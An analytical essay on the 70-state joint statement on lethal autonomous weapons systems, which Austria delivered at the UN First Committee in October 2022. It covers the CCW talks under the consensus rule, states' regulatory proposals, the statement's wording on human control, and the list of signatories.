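# The October 2022 joint statement on autonomous weapons, delivered by Austria for 70 states at the UN First Committee

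## Why the question came to the General Assembly in 2022

On 21 October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt read a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. He spoke for 70 states. Some wanted a treaty on these weapons, while others, including the United States, had long opposed one. Until then, states had discussed the subject mainly in Geneva, in a forum where a single objection can block a decision.

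An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to *Autonomous weapons* (2022), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon uses sensors to detect its surroundings and starts a strike itself on the basis of a generalized target profile. One example would be a munition that circles over an area until it picks up a certain kind of radar signal and then dives on the source. Whoever launched it chose the kind of target, but perhaps not the particular radar or the moment of the attack. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute objects to the word "lethal" because lethality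 depends on how a force uses a weapon, not on its design, and because such a system can do harm without killing anyone.

All UN member states sit in the First Committee. Its yearly session has three stages, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA): a general debate, thematic discussions, and action on draft resolutions and decisions. Kmentt spoke in the thematic discussion on conventional weapons. The day before, the chair had reminded delegates that a speaker for several delegations gets seven minutes (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2022). A joint statement is a speech of this kind, in which governments agree to have their names read out. Nobody votes on it, and it is not binding. A resolution needs a majority, first in the committee and then in the General Assembly, where the same states vote again. The committee usually adopts drafts even when states disagree. In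 2022 it adopted 74 of 75, only 28 of them without a recorded vote. But a General Assembly resolution on weapons is a recommendation. Creating legal duties requires a treaty, which binds only the states that join it.

### Nine years of talks under a consensus rule

The Geneva forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, so a new protocol would be the obvious way to add rules on autonomous weapons. The treaty has 125 parties, according to the Arms Control Association. They took up autonomous weapons in 2013, first in informal meetings, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and just over seventy took part in 2022.

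The Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session* (2022) reproduces the group's mandate, which requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In practice, a text passes only if no delegation objects. The report then goes to a meeting of the CCW's parties, which also decides by consensus. The group could negotiate a protocol only if that meeting gave it a mandate to do so. A government that wants no new rules therefore has several chances to prevent them on its own. It can object to a sentence in the report, refuse the mandate, or use up the week arguing over the agenda.

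Consensus did produce one substantive result, the 11 Guiding Principles that the parties endorsed in 2019. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States reprinted all 11 in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). Several restate existing law, including that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Humans stay responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and they must operate these systems within a responsible chain of human command. Interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use is lawful. States should assess risks and guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. They should also consider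 whether the technology could help them comply with the law, avoid describing it in human terms, and avoid hampering its peaceful uses. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. None of the 11 prohibits a weapon or specifies how much human control is enough, which probably helps explain why all the parties could accept them.

Many delegations hoped to turn the principles into something more definite at the CCW's review conference in December 2021, and the GGE was supposed to prepare for this. According to Boulanin, Russia, joined in particular by India and Cuba, opposed most elements of the GGE's draft report. The chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, could only issue the text as a summary under his own responsibility, which committed nobody. The review conference then had little to work with and mostly renewed the group's existing mandate. Sixteen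 states, including Austria, responded on 17 December with a joint statement condemning the abuse of the consensus rule. The statement did not name Russia, but Boulanin thinks Russia was the target.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the GGE met on 7 March. Most delegations used the first day to condemn the invasion. Russia asked for a postponement, arguing among other things that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of dispute over whether the group could meet, the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, turned the remaining three days into an informal meeting. Freed from the ordinary rules of procedure, delegations could at last discuss one another's written proposals. But an informal meeting cannot adopt anything, and the Russian delegation stayed mostly silent except on Ukraine. Damico held further informal meetings between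 April and June.

Only five days, from 25 to 29 July, were left for formal work. Damico's first draft of the report covered possible limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons, the human involvement that humanitarian law requires, and the responsibility of states for unlawful acts. Boulanin describes the discussion of the draft as intense but generally constructive. Russia and Cuba, and to some extent India, remained critical of most of the text and spent much of their speaking time on formalities, often whether civil society groups could take part.

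The group did adopt a report, but only after most of its content had been cut. In its conclusions, the group listed the options that delegations had put forward, from legally binding instruments to "the option that no further legal measures are needed", and chose none of them. The passage on responsibility was reduced to points that are true of any weapon, namely that a state answers for its wrongful acts and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey humanitarian law. For 2023 the group recommended only that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals. It did not even settle the length of the next session. *No meaningful progress at the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reports that Russia insisted on 10 days and many others wanted 20. Its publisher, Reaching Critical Will, is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which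 campaigns for a treaty. The ICRC was more measured in tone but reached much the same verdict. It thought the conclusions did not acknowledge the specific challenges of autonomous weapons and gave no direction on how to address them.

### What states had proposed

States agreed on more than the thin report showed. By the summer of 2022 the group had received ten written proposals, and Boulanin finds an emerging consensus that a two-tier approach was a useful way to discuss regulation. This approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. States still disagreed about which weapons to prohibit and whether the rules should be legally binding.

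The United Kingdom, a group led by the United States, and Russia started from the view that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) suggested a manual on how that law applies at each stage of a weapon's life, from research to the review of an attack. Its models included the Tallinn Manual, which applies existing law to cyber operations without creating new law. The United States and its five partners offered principles and good practices that each state would implement "as appropriate" in its national system. But they accepted that a weapon incapable of lawful use must not be used, and that designers must not build systems to attack civilians or to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. Russia contributed a paper on the application of international law. It put its view most plainly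 two years later, when it told the CCW's parties that existing law applies fully to these weapons and does not need to be adapted to them (Russian Federation, 2024).

A larger number of states wanted a legally binding instrument. Chile and Mexico submitted elements for one, including a requirement of constant human supervision. Ten delegations, among them Argentina, the Philippines and the State of Palestine, proposed a roadmap under which the next GGE would open negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Eleven delegations drafted such a protocol. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) describes this "Protocol VI" as having seven articles, with prohibitions and regulations, annual conferences, and yearly reports by each party on its compliance. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, also submitted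 a paper in favour of binding rules. On 20 October, the day before Kmentt's speech, Indonesia told the First Committee that the movement's CCW members saw "an urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument". Cuba and India both belong to the movement, so its position did not reliably indicate how individual members acted in Geneva.

A mostly European group between these camps backed two tiers and left the legal form open. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) asked states to "outlaw" lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would allow other systems with autonomous features only with legal review, testing, limits on where and for how long a system operates, and, where technically feasible, a human able to deactivate it. Boulanin also places China's paper in this group. The European prohibition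 is narrow, since it is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon outside its own chain of command. A government that supported "two tiers" could mean this prohibition or the ICRC's wider one, which would cover every autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and every one designed or used to apply force against persons.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about legal force. The US-led paper lists limits on types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation as measures that states "can include" to reduce risk. A paper by 23 states (2022), including Austria, has nearly the same list, but as examples of limits that states should commit to agree on together. The US delegation held that "form should follow function", meaning that states should first settle what limits they need and only then ask whether to put them in a treaty.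 It also accepted that its proposal and the two-tier approach were not necessarily incompatible. States that wanted a treaty answered that developing humanitarian law is part of the CCW's purpose. Russia's objections therefore explain the empty reports of 2021 and 2022, but not the lack of a treaty. If Russia had not objected in July, the group might well have adopted a report with real content, but a mandate to negotiate binding rules would still have needed the consent of the United States and others who thought it premature.

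Austria's position is clearest from the 23-state paper, which Switzerland (2022) presented on 11 March, during the informal part of the first session. The 23 states wanted to prohibit systems that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to agree on limits for all others. They wrote that voluntary measures can complement international rules but "are not a replacement" for them. They also warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if it produced an outcome that matched the urgency of the issue. Boulanin counts the paper among those that expressly call for a legally binding instrument, but that is stronger than its wording, which refers to "multilaterally agreed rules, limits and other measures" and never to a treaty. Fourteen of the 23 also signed a text that does refer to a treaty, either one of the treaty proposals or a written commentary by twelve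 delegations that UNODA lists among the year's submissions. Austria did not, and neither did Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand or Switzerland. Austria's views were close to those of the states seeking a treaty, but it had signed nothing in 2022 that would put off a government opposed to one.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The argument for staying in Geneva is that the states that build autonomous weapons take part in the talks there. A rule on these weapons will do little if those states ignore it, and China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States all took part in the 2022 sessions. They attend partly because other states cannot outvote them. The Russian Federation (2018) praised the CCW for striking "a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defense interests of States". France, India and the United States also regarded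 it as the most appropriate forum, and the European paper reaffirmed this even after the lost week in March.

Critics argued that the consensus rule kept these states in the talks but also prevented the talks from producing results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written for a German foreign policy institute before the July session, Vohs and Köhler (2022) reasoned that the debate would have to move to other forums, because the group needs unanimity and constructive cooperation with Russia was out of the question for the foreseeable future. After July, Chile, Mexico and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots considered the CCW process a dead end. *Laws for LAWS*, a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, proposed negotiations through the General Assembly or in a standalone process. Under this approach, willing states could set legal standards for themselves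 even if major powers stayed out, and those standards could then influence others. The usual precedents are the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined. It is uncertain how far the comparison holds, because autonomy is largely a matter of software rather than an object that an inspector can find in a field, like a mine.

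The General Assembly was a middle option, because the military powers sit there too but none of them can block a text that has a majority. The subject had already begun to move beyond Geneva's disarmament talks. On 7 October the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on new military technologies and human rights, by consensus according to Stop Killer Robots (2022). Six days later, Stop Killer Robots told the First Committee that more than 70 states supported a treaty. Kmentt's 70 states were a different group, which included governments that did not want a treaty. To keep those governments' support, the sponsors avoided directly challenging the CCW. In Boulanin's reading, the statement's immediate intent was not to start a process elsewhere.

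## What the statement says and what it leaves open

The text that Kmentt read runs to about 600 words after the list of names. It begins with the benefits of new technologies, which "hold great promise" and could, "in certain circumstances", help to protect civilians in conflict. Only a few delegations had argued in Geneva that autonomy might improve compliance with humanitarian law, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The United States had gone further in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), suggesting that using a technology that protects civilians is probably more ethical than not using it.

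The signatories then name five kinds of concern (humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical) without explaining them. The chair's summary suggests what governments had in mind. Some delegations feared that nobody would be accountable for a violation, or that biased data and opaque machine learning would make weapons unpredictable. Others raised the possibility of an arms race, of armed groups acquiring the weapons, and of governments using force more readily once fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. Some thought certain systems would violate "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", an old phrase in the law of war.

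The signatories conclude from these concerns that there is "an urgent need" to adopt "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". The words "such as" make the list illustrative. A treaty would fit under "rules", but the list also includes good practices, which may be all that some governments want. In the next sentence, the signatories commit themselves to "strengthening compliance with" international law, which a government can do while believing that the law needs no change.

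The 70 states go on to praise the CCW's work, including the 11 Guiding Principles, and say they are "encouraged" by the proposals discussed there. Their only criticism of nine years of talks is half a sentence conceding that "it has proven difficult" to turn progress into "further concrete outcomes". They do not blame anyone or mention the consensus rule, although Austria and 15 other states had condemned its abuse ten months earlier.

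### The two tiers

The joint statement reports "convergence on key substantive issues" in Geneva, in particular on the two-tier approach, which it describes as prohibiting autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law) and regulating other types. The passage describes the state of the discussion and implicitly welcomes the convergence, but it does not call for the prohibition or commit the signatories to negotiating it.

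Existing law forbids the use of such weapons, as Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted in their 2022 paper. They took the rule from the declaration of the CCW's 2021 review conference, where Russia could have blocked it but did not. Boulanin also treats such weapons as prohibited in effect.

A treaty that repeated the rule could still forbid states to develop or sell such weapons, or name particular kinds that fail the test. The signatories propose neither, so each government would go on applying the test in its own legal reviews. The test is also easy to pass if read narrowly. The US-led paper refers to weapons that "could not, under any circumstances" be used lawfully. A munition that cannot distinguish a tank from a school bus might still be lawful in a desert with no civilians, and would then be regulated rather than banned.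 The joint statement omits the words "under any circumstances", so a government could also read it as covering weapons that are unlawful in the setting for which they were built. The signatories give no detail about the second tier.

The statement does not define an autonomous weapon system. The UK had warned that summer that agreement on definitions would be hard to reach. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the Geneva group, gives only a provisional characterization of such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

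The joint statement's largest omission is any proposal to prohibit weapons that target people. Boulanin distinguishes states that wanted to clarify existing law from states that wanted to go beyond it for ethical and human rights reasons. Argentina and the State of Palestine, both signatories, belonged to the second group and favoured prohibiting anti-personnel systems, as did the ICRC. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty to ban systems that target people as well as those that inherently operate without meaningful human control.

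The statement's legal test cannot replace the ethical argument. The ICRC objects to these weapons partly because people lose agency in decisions to use force and moral responsibility for those decisions becomes diffuse. That objection would still apply to a weapon that attacked only enemy soldiers and never made a mistake, even though such a weapon could pass a test based on humanitarian law. The signatories list ethics among their concerns and among the subjects on which outside organizations contribute, but they base no rule on it.

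### "Appropriate control, judgement and involvement"

The signatories acknowledge that "States may have different understandings of terms like human judgement, control or involvement". Shortly afterwards, in the statement's most important sentence, they emphasize that people must "exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement" over the use of weapons, so that any use complies with international law and humans remain accountable for decisions on the use of force.

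"Control" was the most common term. Human Rights Watch (2018) observed that nearly all states in the GGE wanted to keep human control over the use of force, although a few spoke of "intervention" or "judgment" and some added an adjective such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". The United States argued that the word "risks obscuring the genuine challenges in human-machine interaction". According to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson 2019), the US, France, Russia and the UK objected to any mention of human control in the 2019 GGE report. Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will and is not neutral, but the chair's summary confirms that delegations had no shared understanding of the term and that some doubted its usefulness. The US, France and the UK therefore made a small concession when they endorsed a text containing "control" three years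 later.

"Judgement" is the American term. A US Defense Department directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States illustrates the difference between control and judgement with an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the system recommends, and who therefore controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, automating routine tasks can give an operator more time to think. The US paper adds that the directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

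Four months before Kmentt's speech, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement could be real-time supervision, or only setting the system's operational parameters beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

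The three nouns are joined by "or" in the admission about different understandings, but by "and" in the main sentence. Taken literally, the main sentence therefore requires all three, and the button-presser would not be enough. But "appropriate" applies to each noun, which weakens much of that requirement. The United States calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of human judgement suits every context, and says that less human involvement may be more appropriate in some defensive systems. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Watts calls the American standard "ambiguous and possibly elastic". The joint statement has the same weakness, since it gives no measure of what is appropriate and does not say who decides.

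The signatories ask for all this "in relation to the use of weapons systems", which is also loose wording. The treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots (2018) had asked states to define the weapons of concern as those that lack "meaningful human control" over their "critical functions", meaning the choice of targets and the use of force against them. Someone who decides where and when an attack happens has control in relation to the use of a weapon, but may not control which targets it selects.

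"Meaningful human control" is not precise either. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for a network of academics concerned with robotic weapons, treat it as a placeholder that states still have to define. The British policy uses the phrase "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" but accepts preset parameters. Still, "meaningful" implies a minimum level of control, while an "appropriate" amount can be very small.

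The two terms also differ in purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three functions: to prevent breaches of humanitarian law, to make someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. The joint statement's sentence includes only the first two. It therefore treats human control as a means to lawful and accountable use, much as the United States had when it wrote that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". If a machine one day distinguished soldiers from civilians better than people do, and a commander still answered for the results, these two functions would offer little reason to keep a person involved in choosing targets, but the third still would. The signatories come closest to the third when they write that "the human element is and must remain central in the use of force", but they present this as a recognition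 "shared by many".

### A loitering munition as a test

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition over an area ten kilometres square. It circles for two hours, searching for the signal of one type of air-defence radar, and dives on the first match. Nobody confirms the target, and nobody can call off the munition because it has no radio link. The commander does not know how many radars are in the area or where they are. The case is plausible, since the United States (2020) lists, as one way of using autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the system.

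On a permissive reading, the commander has done everything required before the munition takes off. Its sensor responds to a frequency that civilian equipment does not emit, and its flight is confined to a known area. The United States' 2018 paper gives both precautions as examples of responsible use. The commander has judged that an attack in this area would be lawful, was involved in setting the parameters, and remains answerable for the outcome.

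A stricter government would reply that control ended at the moment of release. According to the ICRC (2019), an operator supervising an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. This commander has no way to intervene. Several delegations in the 2019 talks thought that control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. Another view was that human judgement has to be reasonably close in time to the attack. If a column of ambulances stops beside the radar after ninety minutes, the commander's assessment of the risk to civilians is out of date. Even the United States accepts in its paper that an attack on an authorized target can be "unintended" if the facts have changed since authorization, for instance because of a ceasefire. Governments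 could disagree about whether two hours is too long and still be faithful to the joint statement.

Some weapon releases would fail the statement's requirements on any reading. A commander who had no idea what the sensor would match would hardly be exerting judgement, and a system that launched itself without any human decision would lack human judgement, control and involvement. The accountability clause also stops a government from blaming the machine. Existing law and the Guiding Principles already cover much of this.

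The statement doesn't specify how large an area a munition may search, how long it may fly or whether it needs a radio link. It also doesn't distinguish between munitions that look for radars and those that look for people carrying rifles, although many treaty supporters would prohibit munitions that look for people. The US-led paper at least mentions concrete tools, such as mechanisms that make a munition destroy or deactivate itself, while the joint statement refers only to "limitations and constraints".

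### Where the phrases came from

Much of the wording closely resembles earlier documents. The phrase "human element" had been in GGE reports since at least 2018, and Acheson recounts that the governments that rejected "human control" in 2019 left "human element" in. The closest match for the whole line is in *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), a draft resolution that Austria and five Latin American states submitted to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 September 2022. It stressed "the imperative that the human element remains central in the use of force".

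The Council adopted the resolution a week later without a vote, but "as orally revised" (UN Geneva (2022)). The adopted text, resolution 51/22, refers instead to "the imperative of a human remaining central in the use of force" and omits the draft's reference to "human decision-making over the use of force" (UN Human Rights Council (2022)). A campaign brief by WILPF UK, *5 Reasons Why a Resolution at the UNGA is Vital for Progress* (2023), mistakenly attributes the draft's words to the Council. The joint statement is closer to the draft. "A human" suggests a person, whereas a "human element" could be a choice that someone made at the design stage.

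| Joint statement | Earlier wording | Earlier document |
|---|---|---|
| "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints" | "principles and good practices" | 2022 paper by the United States and five partners |
| proposals on "possible measures and options were presented and discussed" | "presented and discussed a number of proposals on possible measures and options" | 2022 report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts |
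| "the human element is and must remain central in the use of force" | "the human element remains central in the use of force" | Draft resolution at the UN Human Rights Council |
| "humans remain accountable for decisions on the use of force" | "Humans must at all times remain accountable" for such decisions | 2022 paper by the United States and five partners, drawing on the 2018 GGE report |
| "elaborating the normative and operational framework" | "options related to the normative and operational framework" | Mandate of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts |
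| "intensify consideration of this issue" | "intensify the consideration of proposals" | 2022 report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts |

There is no direct evidence that the drafters copied any of these parallel passages. Austria sponsored the draft resolution and delivered the joint statement, so the "human element" line in both could plausibly have a common origin, but the phrase was widely used. Many of the governments had already accepted the same phrases in Geneva, which probably made it easier to collect signatures.

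### A treaty allowed but not required

The signatories' wording differs from the GGE's mandate in two ways. The CCW's parties had told the GGE to elaborate, "by consensus", possible measures and other options related to the normative and operational framework. The signatories "recognise the importance" of elaborating the framework itself, and they leave out "by consensus". The omission doesn't necessarily mean that they reject consensus, because they propose no other decision rule. But nothing in the sentence ties the work to Geneva, where the GGE meets.

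The framework is to regulate autonomous weapons "where appropriate and necessary", "including through internationally agreed rules and limits". A government that thought existing law sufficient could answer that further regulation was not necessary. "Internationally agreed rules and limits" is the strongest language in the text. It goes beyond good practices that each state adopts at home, and it resembles the "multilaterally agreed rules, limits and other measures" in the paper that Austria and 22 other states had submitted in Geneva. Such rules could take the form of a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. The statement does not use the words "treaty", "negotiate" or "legally binding", and it sets no deadline. A later GGE mandate, reproduced by the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), left the same question open more explicitly. It called for elements of an instrument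 "without prejudging its nature".

The signatories welcome two planned conferences, in the Netherlands and Costa Rica, and ask the UN Secretary-General to stay engaged, "including by urging States to make progress towards an outcome at the GGE" in Geneva. They also thank the ICRC, civil society and the "tech community", and say that their participation "greatly enhances" the discussions, a point Russia and Cuba had disputed in July.

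The closing appeal uses the same verb as the GGE's July report, "intensify", but addresses the CCW's parties "together with all UN Member States", which includes the many governments that have never joined the convention. The 70 states ask these governments to consider the issue, but don't propose a resolution, a meeting or any other process in New York. In the last sentence, they commit "to strengthen efforts to address the issue of autonomy in weapon systems". They say they are "committed" to only one other thing, international law, including through human responsibility and accountability in the use of force.

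## Who signed, who did not, and how the statement was read

The statement begins by listing the states that supported it. Slightly more than half are European, counting Cyprus and Georgia.

| Region | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37 | Albania, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Moldova, Monaco, Montenegro, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, San Marino, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
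| Americas | 17 | Argentina, Bahamas, Bolivia, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Peru, United States, Uruguay, Venezuela |
| Asia | 8 | Japan, Kazakhstan, Lebanon, Mongolia, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Sri Lanka, State of Palestine |
| Africa | 4 | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho, Namibia, Sierra Leone |
| Oceania | 4 | Australia, Fiji, Kiribati, New Zealand |

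Of the 70 states, 69 are UN members and one, the State of Palestine, is an observer. *Enough Bullets Made Each Year*, the UN press summary of the meeting, reports that Kmentt spoke for 69 states, probably because it left out either Austria or the State of Palestine.

All 27 EU members except Poland signed. All 30 states then in NATO signed except North Macedonia, Poland and Türkiye. Members of the EU, NATO or both make up 33 of the 70 signatories. Only four of Africa's 54 UN members signed.

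### The list and the 2022 proposals

Boulanin lists ten proposals for the 2022 session of the GGE, the Geneva expert group. They show which governments had been working together before October. The proposals name 40 authors, counting Venezuela, which submitted the Non-Aligned Movement's paper, and 36 of the 40 signed the joint statement.

| 2022 proposal | Named authors | Signed in October | Did not sign |
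|---|---|---|---|
| British proposal for a manual | 1 | 1 | |
| US-led principles and good practices | 6 | 6 | |
| Roadmap towards a new protocol | 10 | 8 | Nigeria, Panama |
| 23-state paper | 23 | 21 | Nigeria, Panama |
| Elements of a treaty (Chile and Mexico) | 2 | 2 | |
| Chinese paper | 1 | 0 | China |
| European two-tier paper | 7 | 7 | |
| Draft Protocol VI | 11 | 9 | Nigeria, Panama |
| Russian paper | 1 | 0 | Russia |
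| Non-Aligned Movement paper | 1 (Venezuela, for the movement) | 1 | |

The US-led group of six states, the group of seven European states and the group of 23 that included Austria had no member in common. Except for El Salvador, every sponsor of the roadmap, the draft protocol and the Chilean and Mexican paper belonged to the group of 23. In October, the three groups appeared on the same list of signatories for the first time that year.

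Some of these governments had already acted together in December 2021, when 16 states, including Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Chile and Mexico, condemned the abuse of the consensus rule. The US-led group of six (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea) did not take part. The October 2022 statement was therefore new mainly because these six signed alongside governments that had drafted a treaty.

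### The absent governments

China, India, Israel, Russia and Türkiye had all attended the Geneva talks that year but did not sign. Brazil, whose ambassador chaired the GGE, and South Africa did not sign either, although both had been among the 16 in December 2021.

According to the verbatim record in the United Nations' *First Committee, 16th meeting* (2022), no government that spoke on 20 October explained why it had not joined the statement, and the next day's press summary reports no explanation either. A government may have refused to join, Austria may never have asked it, or the answer from its capital may have come too late. The speeches do show some of these governments' positions on autonomous weapons.

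Russia repeated that existing law was sufficient and that the CCW was the best venue. It also praised the GGE's July report for its "meaningful conclusions and recommendations", a view few other states shared. India wanted a common understanding of the concepts before states took decisive steps. China said little more than that it was participating constructively in the talks.

Other governments that did not sign asked for more than the joint statement offered. Pakistan called for immediate negotiations on the production, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. Bangladesh wanted new legally binding provisions, and Algeria also favoured binding instruments. Brazil asked for regulation that recognized human control as central. A state's absence from the 70 therefore does not by itself show that it opposed new rules.

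Panama's case shows that a state's absence from the list of signatories proves little. On 20 October, speaking for Austria alone, Kmentt credited Panama and Austria with jointly initiating the Human Rights Council resolution on military technology adopted two weeks earlier. Panama had also sponsored the draft protocol. Also on 20 October, Poland, as a member, and North Macedonia, as a candidate, associated themselves with a speech by the European Union. The EU speaker said that human beings must make the decisions on the use of lethal force and "exert control over the weapons systems they use". That is firmer than any wording on control in the joint statement, which neither government signed.

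### What signatories said in their own names

France and the United States announced their support a day before Kmentt delivered the statement, and both explained how they understood it. France said states must intensify their efforts "in the framework of the CCW" and together build the "operational and normative framework" for these weapons. France thus placed this work in Geneva, where the CCW meets, although the statement named no forum for it.

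The US delegate said that the paper by the United States and its five partners was still the best path forward for the GGE, and that work based on it would help to "identify whether there is a need" for additional standards. Supporters of a treaty considered that question settled. The delegate also repeated that human control "is not a legal requirement as such" but one way to help comply with humanitarian law. The next day the United States was one of the 70 governments that emphasized the "necessity" of appropriate human control, judgement and involvement.

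*U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the United Kingdom also backed the Geneva group. The UN's press summary of the British speech doesn't mention the subject, but such summaries are heavily abridged. Spain called the CCW the right framework, and Japan and South Korea praised it too. Australia was "encouraged by the return to a consensus outcome" in July. Germany was less content and asked the CCW's parties to show flexibility at their November meeting and to give the group enough time in 2023.

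In the Netherlands' *Seventy-Seventh Session of the UN General Assembly First Committee in New York* (2022), Ambassador Robert in den Bosch described the CCW as the appropriate framework "now and in the future" but stressed "the need for concrete results". He went further than the joint statement in wanting both an explicit prohibition of weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulation of the rest "based on clear definitions".

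In *Conventional Weapons* (2022), the written version of its speech, Italy aligns itself with Austria's group statement, but the UN's verbatim record includes only its alignment with the EU. Since Italy is on the list of signatories, the difference probably has no political meaning. The Italian delegate also spoke of adapting the structure and scope of the CCW to new norms and military technologies.

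Signatories that wanted a treaty continued to demand one. New Zealand counted legally binding rules among the most pressing tasks, and Guatemala said that a binding instrument should regulate the use of new technology in weapons. The Philippines also wanted to work through the CCW in Geneva, and asked its parties to start negotiating the draft protocol, which the United States considered premature. Costa Rica raised an objection that the joint statement barely mentions. Its delegate argued that people build their own biases into the technology they deploy, so programming machines to target victims means "arming and automating our own biases".

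### How observers interpreted it

The first published assessments came mostly from organizations that wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems at UN General* describes it as the largest cross-regional group statement ever made in UN discussions of the issue. UNA-UK's *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* makes the same claim, but UNA-UK is not an independent source. It is a British charity that promotes the United Nations, hosts the coordinator of the UK branch of Stop Killer Robots, and had lobbied the British government to sign.

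The claim is probably correct if a cross-regional group means one assembled specifically to speak about autonomous weapons. The 70 states far outnumber the groups of 16 in 2021 and 23 in early 2022. Indonesia's speech for the Non-Aligned Movement on 20 October represented more states, about 120 across several continents, but the movement is a standing bloc and the speech dealt with conventional weapons in general.

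Stop Killer Robots and UNA-UK both make the statement sound stronger than it is. Stop Killer Robots says the signatories emphasized the need for a combination of prohibitions and regulations, but they only reported convergence on that approach. UNA-UK adds the words "legally binding" to the prohibition.

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organization that also campaigns for a treaty, gives a more careful assessment. In *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, Moyes (2022) argues that the statement's significance lies "more in the political dynamics around it than in the detailed wording". He writes that Austria drafted it for broad appeal, without settling the disputes over whether the outcome should be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only way forward. As a result, Austria could speak both for governments demanding a treaty and for many NATO states that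 had avoided the idea.

One objection to that account is that Austria won broad support by keeping the text vague. The United States and the Philippines could both sign it within a day of recommending incompatible next steps, without giving anything up. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation. Elizabeth Minor, writing for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung in February 2023, saw broad convergence on the two-tier approach but warned that the level of agreement "should not be overstated", since states still disagreed on technical details and on whether new international law was needed.

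The EU's speech gives some idea of what its supporters gave up in the joint statement. Of the 37 European signatories, 33 had associated themselves with the speech, all except Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On Thursday these 33 governments supported the plain requirement that people exert control over the weapons they use, and on Friday they accepted the joint statement's "appropriate control, judgement and involvement". There is no evidence that Austria started from the EU's wording and weakened it, but language as direct as the EU's would have been difficult for a US delegation that had just denied that control was a legal requirement.

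Moyes and Stop Killer Robots answer that the grouping itself was an achievement. In Geneva, governments had spoken and submitted papers in fixed groups, but here they were willing to appear together publicly across those groups. The campaign concedes that the signatories disagreed about what form an international response should take, but it considers their joint action "an important building block" towards a treaty.

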